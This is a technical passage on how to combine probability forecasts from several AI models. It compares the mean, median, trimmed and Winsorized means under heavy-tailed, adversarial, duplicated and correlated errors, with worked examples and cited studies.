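The best-known intermediate case comes from a 1960 paper by the statistician John Tukey, who wanted to settle a disagreement with colleagues over his distrust of extreme observations (Kafadar 2003, *John Tukey and Robustness*). He mixed two normal distributions with the same centre, one with three times the standard deviation of the other, and varied the share of the wider one. If that share is 10% and the narrower distribution has variance 1, the variance of a single estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.80, so the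 mean of n estimates has variance 1.80/n. The central density is 0.372, so the median's variance is also 1.80/n. The mean therefore loses its advantage over the median when one estimate in ten is three times as noisy as the rest.

A trimmed mean does better than both. Jurečková and her co-authors give its large-sample variance as

V(α) = [average of (x − μ)² over the kept range, with dropped estimates counting as 0, + 2αc²] / (1 − 2α)²

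for a symmetric distribution, where c is the distance from the centre to the edge of the kept range. For Tukey's mixture the result is 1.31/n with 6% dropped from each end, 1.30/n with 10%, 1.35/n with 20% and 1.39/n with 25%. The exact share hardly matters, as long as it is neither zero nor close to one half. By Hampel's figures the mean is about 70% efficient here, which implies that no rule could do much better than 1.26/n.

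The table shows variances in large pools as multiples of the mean's variance under the same errors.

| Rule | Normal errors | Laplace errors | 10% of errors three times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% per side | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Trimmed mean, 25% per side | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Median | 1.57 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Tukey recommended the trimmed mean as a "frequently useful compromise". Compared with the plain mean, a 10% trim raises the variance by 6% when the errors are normal and lowers it by 28% when one error in ten comes from a distribution three times as wide. He also thought it made little sense to read efficiency figures more precisely than to within 10%.

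Pools of AI forecasts are rarely large, and the differences between the methods shrink in small pools. For five normal estimates with σ = 1, the mean has a variance of 0.200 and the median 0.287. *On Small Samples and the Use of Robust Estimators in Loss Reserving* (Jeng, 2010) gives 0.227 for the trimmed mean that drops one estimate from each side. Under Laplace errors, the median of five has a variance only 12% below the mean's, compared with 50% in large pools, and the trimmed mean's is 19% below. Trimming therefore works better than the median in a pool of five, even under the textbook distribution that favours the median. Under Tukey's mixture, the mean of five has a variance of 0.360 and the median 0.345.

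If a combined forecast is right on average, its variance is added to the expected Brier score. Suppose a single estimate has a standard deviation of 0.10. With normal errors, the mean of five estimates adds 0.0020 to the score and the median adds 0.0029. If 10% of the errors instead come from a distribution three times as wide, the mean adds 0.0036 and the median slightly less than 0.0035. The median is therefore worse by 0.0009 in the first case and better by less than 0.0002 in the second. Both differences are tiny beside 0.21, the expected score of a forecaster who knows that an event's true probability is 0.30.

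The median has a much larger advantage over the mean when large errors fall in one direction. Suppose the true probability is 0.30, sound estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each reply has an independent 10% chance of being recorded as 0.97 because of a parsing fault. With five replies, the mean adds 0.0130 to the expected Brier score, the trimmed mean 0.0067 and the median 0.0049. Most of the median's 0.0049 comes from the 0.9% of pools in which three or more replies are wrong. The median's advantage over the mean is about 0.008, some fifty times its advantage under Tukey's milder mixture. An operator deciding whether to use the median should therefore look for large errors that recur in one direction, rather than test whether the errors are exactly normal.

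All these figures assume independent errors, and errors that the models share reduce the gains from every rule.

### What the theorems promise

Recent theoretical results support the trimmed mean more strongly, but mainly for unbounded quantities. If the variance is known only to be finite, the mean of n observations can miss the true value by 10σ/√n or more with a probability of up to 1%. For normal data, the corresponding distance is 2.6σ/√n. According to *Robust, sub-Gaussian mean estimators in metric spaces* (2025), the trimmed mean's accuracy on heavy-tailed or corrupted data is comparable to that of the plain mean on normal data.

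Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, proved a version of this that requires only a finite variance. The number of values to drop from each side depends on the desired confidence, not on the sample size, and is five for 95% confidence. Their general bound on the error is then about 41σ/√n, compared with 1.96σ/√n for the mean of normal data. They obtain much better constants under further assumptions, but write that the terms in those results are also too large to mean much in practice. The theorem shows how the error shrinks in large samples, but it doesn't help someone combining fifteen forecasts, because dropping five from each side would leave only five.

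Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson, who did much of the earlier work, extended the trimmed mean to data with many dimensions in *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019). In their survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019), they describe the trimmed mean's robustness to deliberately corrupted data as an important advantage over rival methods. The survey's version uses one half of the data to set the cut-off points and applies them to the other half, which is sensible for thousands of measurements but not for five.

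The plain mean of probabilities already has the kind of guarantee these theorems give. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the mean of n independent estimates differs from its expected value by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²), whatever the distribution of the errors. Trimming can improve on this only if the sound estimates lie much closer together than the full range from 0 to 1, as in the example with the parsing fault.

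### Skewed pools

So far the sound estimates have been symmetric, so their mean and median approach the same number as the pool grows. When the estimates are skewed, the mean and median approach different numbers, and a larger pool doesn't remove the difference. Estimates of rare events are often skewed because they are close to 0 and far from 1. For example, the ten estimates 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.33 have a mean of 0.08 and a median of 0.035.

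| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.080 |
| Winsorized mean, one per side | 0.065 |
| Trimmed mean, one per side | 0.058 |
| Winsorized mean, two per side | 0.051 |
| Trimmed mean, two per side | 0.045 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.044 |
| Median | 0.035 |

None of these estimates looks like an obvious mistake, yet the mean is more than twice the median. Trimming more estimates from each end lowers the forecast, because it removes 0.33 and 0.18 from the high end and only 0.01 and 0.01 from the low end.

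Whether the mean or the median is right depends on why the pool is skewed. If each model is equally likely to be the one whose probability is correct, the chance of the event is the mean, 0.080, and using the median of 0.035 adds 0.045² = 0.0020 to the expected Brier score. If instead all the models read the same evidence and add noise that is symmetric in log-odds, the median approaches the true probability as the pool grows, while the mean stays too high. For example, if the true probability is 0.03 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the mean of a very large pool approaches 0.046, which is about 50% too high. For the pool of ten, if the true probability is 0.035, using the mean adds 0.0020 to the expected Brier score. Under the log score, the median's underestimate in the first case adds 0.022 to the expected loss, more than the 0.017 added by the mean's overestimate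 in the second.

In his survey, Hampel thought it a fallacy to assume that statisticians always want the expected value of their observations, "however wrong they be". Often they want a value typical of most of the data. But he also listed cases where robust methods do not apply, such as estimating the average of a distribution of incomes. The highest incomes are real, so dropping them makes the estimate wrong. The high estimates in a skewed pool may be errors, or they may be valid like the high incomes.

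In small samples, a biased rule can be more accurate than an unbiased one if its variance is low enough. Jeng tested this for insurance data, where actuaries routinely drop the highest and lowest of a few figures. For five observations from a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail, dropping one from each side gives a result 23% too low on average, but the plain mean's expected squared error is 1.59 times that of the trimmed mean. For the exponential distribution, which has a lighter tail, the bias is 16% and the plain mean is slightly better. In a worked example with eleven years of claims, one year's growth factor was 6.54, while the others ranged from 1.11 to 3.91. The implied reserve was 33.3 million with means, 25.5 million with trimmed means and 22.0 million with medians.

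*Case study*, a textbook chapter on simulation, shows the same trade-off for samples of ten from a skewed distribution with heavy tails and a standard deviation of 1. The trimmed mean had a typical error of 0.246, the median 0.303 and the mean 0.333. In larger samples the mean had the smallest error, because its variance kept falling while the bias of the other two stayed the same. The right tail in these examples has no upper limit, so trimming can help more than it can with probabilities.

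### How many estimates to drop

A trimming rule can drop only whole estimates, so there are few ways to trim a small pool. The table shows how much accuracy each option loses when errors are normally distributed, how many bad estimates it can tolerate, and how often a pool would contain more than that if each estimate had an independent 10% chance of being bad.

| Pool size | Dropped per side | Extra variance over the mean, normal errors | Bad estimates tolerated | Pools with more bad estimates than that |
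|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (median) | 35% | 1 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 14% | 1 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 2 (median) | 43% | 2 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 26% |
| 10 | 2 | 13% | 2 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 4 (median) | 38% | 4 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 2 | 8% | 2 | 18% |
| 15 | 3 | 14% | 3 | 5.6% |
| 15 | 7 (median) | 53% | 7 | under 0.01% |

In a pool of three, the only alternative to the mean is the median, which raises variance by a third under normal errors and lowers it by about 5% under Tukey's mixture. The median makes sense only if gross errors are a real danger. In a pool of five, dropping the highest and lowest estimates is a reasonable default. With ten or fifteen estimates, dropping about 20% from each end raises variance by 13–14% under normal errors, and few pools will contain more gross errors than the trimming can handle. If fewer than one in ten estimates are gross errors, a lighter trim is enough.

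Statisticians disagree about the best share of observations to trim. Sawilowsky (2002), in *A Measure Of Relative Efficiency For Location Of A Single Sample*, describes two camps, one that drops 20% or 25% from each end and another that drops 5% or 10%. He also reports simulations by Rosenberger and Gasko that looked for the trim with the smallest variance. For a contaminated normal distribution, the best trim was 16.1% per side in samples of ten and 8.7% in samples of twenty, both fewer than two observations per side. For Laplace errors it was 34% and 37%, and for Cauchy errors 40% and 39%. Oliveira and colleagues mention a 1977 comparison on real data sets by Stephen Stigler, in which the 10% trimmed mean was often among the best rules, and a later analysis that only partly agreed. Advice from forecasting studies mostly falls between 10% and 30%.

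A trimming percentage can mislead in small pools because software rounds down the number of estimates to drop. GSL's *Robust Location Estimates*, a numerical library's manual page, defines the number dropped from each end as αn rounded down, where α is the trimming share and n is the number of estimates. A 10% trimmed mean of five estimates therefore drops nothing and equals the plain mean, as does a 25% trimmed mean of three, so comparing either with the plain mean will show no difference. Dropping a fixed number instead trims more heavily when some models fail to answer a question, because the pool is smaller. Jeng points out that dropping the highest and lowest removes 18% of eleven observations but 40% of five.

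Dropping only estimates more than three standard deviations from the mean cannot replace trimming in small pools, because this rule never removes anything from a pool of ten or fewer. An outlier raises the standard deviation, so no estimate in a pool of n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 1.79 for five estimates and 2.85 for ten. In the default example, with estimates of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60, the outlier is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean.

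The median absolute deviation avoids this problem. It is the median of the estimates' distances from their median, here 0.01, and the estimate of 0.60 is 57 times that far away. The statistician Peter Huber devised a rule that can use this deviation as its measure of spread. The rule counts any estimate beyond a set distance from the centre as if it lay exactly at that distance. With the usual scaling and a cut-off of 1.5, it gives 0.036 for the five default estimates. The result approaches the mean as the cut-off rises and the median as it falls. In Sawilowsky's tests on seven data sets from education and psychology, Huber's rule generally gave narrower confidence intervals than trimmed means did. But if three of five models give exactly the same number, the median absolute deviation is zero and the rule can't use it to set the cut-off distance.

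### Winsorizing

The Winsorized mean replaces each extreme estimate with the nearest one that remains, whereas the trimmed mean drops it. Kafadar quotes Tukey, who credited Winsor with the principle that a wild observation's direction deserves attention even though its size can't be trusted. In the skewed pool of ten, Winsorizing one estimate per side gives 0.065 and trimming gives 0.058, because Winsorizing counts the estimate of 0.33 as a second 0.18. If the high estimates reflect real evidence, Winsorizing loses less of it.

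With normal errors, the Winsorized mean and the trimmed mean of five estimates have almost the same variance, 0.226 and 0.227. Both tolerate the same number of bad estimates, but Winsorizing does worse beyond that number. If Winsorizing replaces the lowest and highest of five estimates with their nearest neighbours, those neighbours each carry 40% of the weight, so a second outlier on the same side counts twice. For the estimates 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.50 and 0.60, the mean is 0.236, the Winsorized mean 0.218, the trimmed mean 0.187 and the median 0.03. Hampel warned of "surprising side effects", and Oliveira and colleagues cite experiments by Dixon and Yuen in which trimming usually did better.

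## Adversarial and duplicated estimates

An adversary chooses the estimate that does the most damage and may see the others first. For years, panels of banks set the benchmark interest rates Libor and Euribor by each submitting a rate, and the published figure was a trimmed mean that dropped roughly 15–25% of the submissions at each end. A bank with contracts tied to the benchmark could profit by moving its submission slightly up or down. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2017), in *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor*, found that other ways of setting the rate could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation. The working paper it was based on, *Are interest rate fixings fixed?*, considered up to three banks manipulating at once. Larger panels reduced each bank's effect on the rate, as did using the median instead of a trimmed mean.

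### What trimming guarantees

If at most k of n estimates are bad and n is greater than 2k, dropping the k lowest and k highest leaves at least one estimate, and the average of those left lies within the range of the sound estimates. The k lowest estimates and the lowest one left make k + 1 estimates, and at most k of these are bad. At least one is therefore sound, so the lowest one left cannot be below the lowest sound estimate. By the same argument, the highest one left cannot be above the highest sound estimate.

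The median is the trimmed mean that drops as many estimates as possible, leaving one if n is odd and two if n is even. If a minority of the estimates are bad, the median drops at least that number from each side, so the same proof applies. The guarantee fails once half the estimates are bad. For example, the median of 0.2, 0.2, 1 and 1 is 0.6, although both good estimates are 0.2.

The adversary can still push the result to the edge of the sound range. If three of seven estimates are bad and all three are 1, the median is the highest of the four sound estimates. Two bad estimates can also move the median to the highest sound estimate if the sound ones are split between low and high values. With sound estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 and two bad estimates of 1, the median is 0.9, and so is the trimmed mean that drops two estimates per side.

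### Worst cases in a pool of seven

Suppose seven models give honest estimates of 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.40. An adversary takes over one or two of the models, choosing those with low estimates to push the result up and those with high estimates to push it down. The middle columns of the table show how far down and up the adversary can move each result. The last column shows the largest shift that one or two compromised models could cause in a pool of seven, whatever the honest estimates are.

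| Rule | All honest | One bad | Two bad | Largest shift in any pool, one / two bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.210 | 0.153 to 0.341 | 0.110 to 0.467 | 0.14 / 0.29 |
| Log-odds mean, clipped at 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.192 | 0.126 to 0.370 | 0.085 to 0.576 | 0.27 / 0.50 |
| Trimmed mean, one per side | 0.198 | 0.154 to 0.254 | 0.110 to 0.424 | 0.20 / 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean, two per side | 0.190 | 0.157 to 0.240 | 0.117 to 0.307 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
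| Median | 0.200 | 0.150 to 0.220 | 0.120 to 0.300 | 1 / 1 |

In this pool, the median is the hardest to push up. If the true probability is 0.20, two bad members can add 0.071 to the mean's expected Brier score but only 0.010 to the median's. Trimming one estimate from each end gives little protection against two bad members, since one of their estimates remains.

The ranking is reversed in the last column. Changing k of n estimates moves the mean by at most k/n. A trimmed mean that drops t estimates from each end can move by as much as k/(n − 2t), because it averages fewer estimates. If four of seven honest estimates are 0 and three are 1, replacing one of the 0s with a bad estimate of 1 moves the median from 0 to 1.

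An adversary also gains nothing by submitting extreme values to a rule that would trim them. Two bad estimates of 0.40, equal to the highest honest one, raise the median to 0.300 and the two-per-side trimmed mean to 0.307, exactly as two estimates of 1 would. With the bad estimates at 0.40, the plain mean rises only to 0.296. So the median loses its advantage over the plain mean if the adversary has to stay within the range of the honest estimates, for example because someone inspects the outliers.

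### Regret as a minimax problem

Staying within the range of the sound estimates does not make a result accurate. A stricter standard compares it with the best forecast that anyone could have made from the forecasters' information. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, imagine an observer who sees all the evidence behind the estimates and knows how it is related. The aggregator sees only the estimates. Under the Brier score, the aggregator's expected disadvantage is the average squared distance between the two forecasts:

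regret of f = the largest value of E[(f(p₁, …, pₙ) − p\*)²] over all the situations considered possible

Here f is the combination rule and p\* is the observer's forecast. The minimax rule is the f with the smallest worst-case regret. It is as if the aggregator first picks a rule and an opponent then picks the situation in which that rule does worst.

Without restrictions on the situation, no rule can do better than always answering 0.5, which has a regret of 0.25. For example, suppose an event happens exactly when two coins land differently, and each of two forecasters sees one coin. Both say 0.5, while the observer sees both coins and knows the answer. Arieli and colleagues therefore study narrower sets of situations.

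In one class, one of two forecasters knows everything the other knows and possibly more, but the aggregator doesn't know which one it is. The plain mean has a regret of 0.0625. In its worst case, one forecaster knows nothing and says 0.5 while the other knows the outcome, so the mean is 0.25 or 0.75 and always misses by 0.25, a squared error of 0.0625. Following the more extreme forecaster is worse, with a regret of at least 0.0714. A rule that gives more weight to estimates near 0 or 1 achieves the best possible regret, (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225. When the estimates are at most 0.4 apart, the rule weights each estimate p by 1/(p(1 − p)), so 0.5 and 0.9 combine to 0.794, compared with a mean of 0.70.

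In another class, the two forecasters' pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. If the aggregator also knew the base rate, Bayes' rule would give the observer's forecast exactly. Arieli and colleagues substitute the mean of the two estimates for the unknown base rate and obtain a regret of 0.0260. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) shows how to compute nearly optimal rules for this problem. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, found a simple formula with a regret just under 0.0226, close to the lower bound of 0.0225. The formula multiplies the sum of the two log-odds by a constant α, and setting α = 0.5 gives the log-odds mean.

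The constant has to be below 1 because each estimate already includes the base rate. In an example by Chen and colleagues, the base rate is 0.8 and both forecasters estimate 8/9. Adding their log-odds counts the base rate twice and gives 0.985, when the right answer is 0.941. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.889, which is too low. For events that remain uncertain even to the observer, Chen and colleagues report that α = 0.585 gives a regret of 0.0255, compared with 0.0625 for the plain mean.

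These results, all for two estimates, favour rules that give confident forecasters more weight, which is dangerous if the confident forecaster is the adversary. They do not support using the median or trimming.

More forecasters do not solve the problem. Arieli and colleagues prove that the best possible regret approaches 0.25 as the number of independent, equally informed forecasters grows. Suppose three quarters of a large pool say 0.75 and a quarter say 0.25. That pattern can mean yes if the base rate is 0.5 and no if it is 0.7, so an aggregator who doesn't know the base rate can't tell which. It therefore helps to find out the base rate if possible. Their lower bound is 0.25 − 3√(log n / n), which is negative for fewer than about a thousand forecasters, so it doesn't limit how well an aggregator can do with a pool of fifteen. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows, however,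 that the mean does substantially better than a randomly chosen forecaster if the forecasters' information overlaps so that each additional forecaster adds less value. Extremizing helps further when the base rate is known.

The observer's forecast may even lie outside the range of the estimates. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example with two calibrated rain forecasters. The first gives a 1/3 chance of rain on each day in the first two thirds of the period and 2/3 on each day after that. The second gives 2/3 on each day in the first third and 1/3 on each day after that. For both to be calibrated, it must rain on two thirds of the days in the first and last thirds of the period, and never in the middle third. On those middle days both forecasters give 1/3, so the mean, the median and the log-odds mean are all 1/3. An aggregator can do better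 only by looking at the pattern of estimates over many days.

If the aggregator knows how good each source is but not how the sources are correlated, the cautious choice may be to use only one. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) proves that for a yes/no state and a choice between two actions, relying on the best single source gives the highest guaranteed payoff. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) shows that when there are many equally good sources, following one at random is the best rule for yes/no recommendations. Both results assume the worst possible correlation, so they are too pessimistic for an aggregator who has measured the actual correlation.

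### When some forecasters are adversarial

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, add k adversaries to the minimax problem. Each forecaster reports only yes or no. The sound forecasters are equally accurate but may be correlated. The adversaries know the outcome, see all the reports and can collude. With x yes reports among n, the trimmed mean is 0 if x is at most k, 1 if x is at least n − k, and (x − k)/(n − 2k) in between. Guo and Kong prove that the trimmed mean is optimal under absolute loss, |p − y|, if the adversaries' share is small enough.

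Suppose nine sound forecasters and one adversary predict an event with a base rate of one half. Each sound forecaster is right 80% of the time. When the event happens, an average of 7.2 sound forecasters say yes and the adversary says no. The mean is then 0.72 on average, a loss of 0.28. The trimmed mean is (7.2 − 1)/8 = 0.775, a loss of 0.225. The theorem covers this example as long as adversaries make up no more than 37.5% of the forecasters.

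But absolute loss is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 60% chance minimises expected absolute loss by answering 100%. The theorem therefore supports trimming for someone who wants a decision rather than an honest probability.

Under the Brier score, the optimal rule has the same shape but less extreme ends. In the example, it rises in a straight line from 0.225 for one yes report to 0.775 for nine, and its regret is 0.174. The trimmed mean has a regret of 0.225. In its worst case, the sound forecasters err together, and 22.5% of the time the trimmed mean gives 0 to an event that happens or 1 to an event that doesn't. The plain mean's regret is at most 0.208, so trimming is worse than plain averaging here. To use the optimal rule, the aggregator must know the base rate and the forecasters' accuracy. Guo and Kong show that without both, no rule has a lower regret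 than always answering 0.5.

They also tested the rules on 100 image classifiers that each decided whether a picture belonged to a given class. When the added adversaries always contradicted the majority, the optimal Brier rule did best and majority voting did nearly as well. The mean did well against a few of these adversaries but got worse quickly as more were added. When a few adversaries answered at random, the mean beat the optimal rule, which was too cautious. Majority voting is the median of yes/no reports, so the experiment supports using the median when most members of the pool are accurate and the adversaries consistently oppose them.

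The protection is much weaker when forecasters report probabilities. Suppose one sound forecaster knows the outcome and says 1, the other sound forecasters know only the base rate and say 0.5, and one adversary says 0. The same reports could arise if the outcome were no, with the informed forecaster saying 0 and the adversary saying 1. No rule can do better than answering 0.5, and Guo and Kong prove that a single adversary can force a regret of 0.25, however many sound forecasters there are. The median and the trimmed mean stay within the range of the sound forecasts in this example, but they lose the only useful information in the pool.

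### Copies and close relatives

Trimming tolerates a limited number of bad estimates, but related models can all make the same error without anyone intending it. Suppose two unrelated models give 0.30 and 0.40, and three versions of another model give 0.58, 0.60 and 0.61. The median is 0.58, the trimmed mean is 0.527 and the mean is 0.498. None of the related models' estimates looks odd, and a test based on the median absolute deviation, here 0.03, would instead flag the unrelated models, whose estimates are about nine and six times that distance from the median.

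If three of five estimates are identical copies, the copied value is the median wherever the other two fall, and it gets 60% of the weight in the mean. In a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest estimates, it gets two thirds of the weight if both other estimates lie on the same side of it, and all of the weight otherwise. Now suppose the five estimates come from four distinct models, with one counted twice. If the models' estimates are equally likely to fall in any order, the duplicated model sets the median in half of all pools, and each of the others does so in one sixth.

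The containment proof shows why more trimming cannot help. If a fault affects the whole family, k is 3 and n would have to be at least 7. An adversary who can add copies to the pool can control the median without submitting any extreme estimates. Ordinary pools face a similar risk because frontier models' forecasts can be highly correlated, as Peng and colleagues note.

### One vote per family, or weights by family

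The simplest remedy is to average the estimates within each model family and treat each average as one estimate. In the example, the three related models average 0.597, so the pool becomes 0.30, 0.40 and 0.597, with a median of 0.40 and a mean of 0.432. If one model in a family might be faulty, the family's median can replace its average.

Giving each model family one vote helps only if the related models are not much more reliable than the others. Suppose the true probability is 0.60 if the family is right and 0.35 otherwise. The original median of 0.58 then has a better expected Brier score than the family-vote median of 0.40 when the chance that the family is right exceeds 56%.

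Weighting is less drastic. Suppose all models have equally large errors, errors in different families are independent, and the correlation between errors within a family is ρ. The average of m relatives then has an error variance of (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m times that of a single model. The weights that minimise the variance of the combined estimate are inversely proportional to these variances, so a family of m models should get

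m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) votes

Three models from the same family together get the weight of three unrelated models if their errors are independent, 1.5 if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, 1.15 if it is 0.8, and one if they are exact copies. The table gives the variance of the combined estimate for five models, three from one family and two unrelated, as a multiple of a single model's variance.

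| Correlation within the family | One vote per model | One vote per family | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.259 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.296 | 0.286 |
| 0.8 | 0.392 | 0.319 | 0.317 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Giving each model family one vote works better than giving each model one vote once the correlation exceeds about 0.36. At a correlation of 0.8, one vote per family is almost as good as the best weights, so an aggregator who knows that the models are closely related gains little by estimating the correlation exactly.

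The remedies differ mainly in what the aggregator has to know.

| Remedy | Result in the example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Median, one vote per model | 0.580 | Nothing about the models |
| Median, one vote per family | 0.400 | Which models are related |
| Mean, one vote per family | 0.432 | Which models are related |
| Mean, weights by family, ρ = 0.8 | 0.440 | Which models are related, and their error correlation on past questions |
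| Best single model | Depends on the model | A reliable ranking of the models |

Family votes can also be combined with trimming, but the containment guarantee then depends on the number of bad families instead of the number of bad models. With three families, the guarantee holds for the median only if at most one family is bad.

Deciding which models belong to the same family is the main difficulty. Repeated runs of one model clearly do, but two models from different companies may also share training data or read the same search results. Agreement alone is weak evidence that models are related, because good forecasters also agree when the evidence is clear. Correlated errors on resolved questions are better evidence, but a pool of fifteen models has 105 pairwise correlations to estimate. An adversary can also disguise copies by giving them different names and adding a little noise to each,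 so family voting is safe only if the aggregator controls who can join the pool.

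## Why shared errors limit what any rule can gain

Giving each model family one vote corrects only for models known to be related, but models from different companies can also make the same mistake. If five models all put an event's probability at about 0.6 when it is really 0.3, there is no outlier to drop, and no rule that stays within the range of the estimates can get close to 0.3.

### Shared and individual errors

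On a scale where errors add, such as log-odds, write model i's estimate as

xᵢ = t + s + eᵢ

where t is the true value, s is the error that all the models share on this event, and eᵢ is the model's individual error. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which deals with choosing models for a group, represents equally correlated errors in the same way, as one common factor plus independent noise for each model.

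If every estimate rises by the same amount, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean all rise by that amount. As Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, point out, the shared error therefore passes through any such rule unchanged. For a rule g,

g(x₁, …, xₙ) = t + s + g(e₁, …, eₙ)

The rules differ only in the last term, which contains the individual errors.

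Suppose the true probability is 0.30, the shared error is +0.80 in log-odds, and the individual errors are −0.50, −0.20, 0, 0.20 and 1.50. The five estimates are then 0.37, 0.44, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.81. The log-odds mean is 0.54, while the median and the trimmed mean are both 0.49. The median and the trimmed mean completely remove the effect of the individual errors here, but they are still 0.19 too high because of the shared error. Without the shared error, the median would be 0.30 and the log-odds mean 0.34.

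The plain mean of these probabilities is 0.53. It doesn't pass on the shared error exactly, because a given change in log-odds moves a probability near 0.5 more than it moves a probability near 0 or 1. The difference is small here, since the shared error raises the plain mean by 0.17 and the median by 0.19.

### What correlation does to the variance

Let each estimate's error have a variance of 1, and let r be the shared part of it. If the individual errors are independent of one another and of the shared error, r is also the correlation between any two models' errors. The variance of a rule's error is then

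r + (1 − r)v

where v is the variance the rule would have if all the errors were independent. For five normal errors, v is 0.200 for the mean, 0.227 for the trimmed mean that drops one estimate per side, and 0.287 for the median. With a correlation of 0.77, the mean has a variance of 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.200 = 0.816, and the median 0.836.

| Correlation between models | Mean | Trimmed mean, one per side | Median | Median's extra variance over the mean |
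|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.287 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.440 | 0.459 | 0.501 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.614 | 0.643 | 7% |
| 0.77 | 0.816 | 0.822 | 0.836 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.920 | 0.923 | 0.929 | 1% |

When errors are highly correlated, the median loses almost no accuracy relative to the mean, but it also gains less when errors have heavy tails. If the individual errors follow a Laplace distribution, the trimmed mean of five estimates has 19% less variance than the mean when the errors are independent, but only about 1% less when their correlation is 0.77.

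The exception is a single broken model in a pool that otherwise agrees. Trimming removes most of its mistake because the other models don't share it, even if the models' errors are usually highly correlated. Suppose a parsing fault adds 3 to one model's log-odds in a pool of five, where each model's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between errors is 0.77. The fault moves the mean by 0.6, raising the mean's expected squared error from 0.82 to 1.18. The median's expected squared error rises only from 0.84 to 0.87. High correlation also makes the fault easier to spot, since the other four estimates lie close together. Trimming does not correct shared errors, such as those caused by a search outage that misleads all five models.

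### How many independent models a pool is worth

The formula for a model family's votes also works for a whole pool. For k models whose errors correlate at r, it gives the effective number of estimates, meaning how many independent ones would have an equally precise mean:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 3 models | 5 models | 15 models | Upper limit |
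|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.27 | 2.88 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derived bounds of this kind for sources with jointly normal errors. The same limit applies to large groups of human-built models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) sorted up to 58 COVID-19 forecasting models into 20 clusters, one of which contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. By the formula, those 14 are equivalent to 1.15 independent models.

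The cleanest measurements of shared errors in language models come from questions with fixed answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of 529 quantities and collected 2.5 million answers. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. The errors of two answers from the same model typically had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty such answers worth 1.10 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, so thirty would be worth 1.65.

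Averaging the logarithms of thirty answers from one model reduced its typical error by 1.7%, and taking the median instead reduced it by 1.0%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%. Letting the models discuss their answers cut disagreement within groups of five by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so agreement reached through discussion is poor evidence of accuracy. The models were small and had extended reasoning switched off, so stronger systems may behave differently.

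Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small model trade on the answers to factual questions. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. This effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the group grew from 5 to 40 copies, and the group was never more accurate than a single copy. The errors of models from different families correlated at 0.40. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have raised both correlations.

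Part of the correlation may come from the training stage that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared two sizes of the model Tulu 3 before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller size and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one.

The evidence is mixed on whether picking models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between models that were individually accurate. In the data of Fortuna and Bertalanič, average errors per question correlated almost as strongly between model families (0.825) as within them (0.833).

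### Three models on 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models that their developers have since replaced. Each error was the model's estimate minus the outcome, 0 or 1. The errors correlated at 0.822 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.748 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.742 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77.

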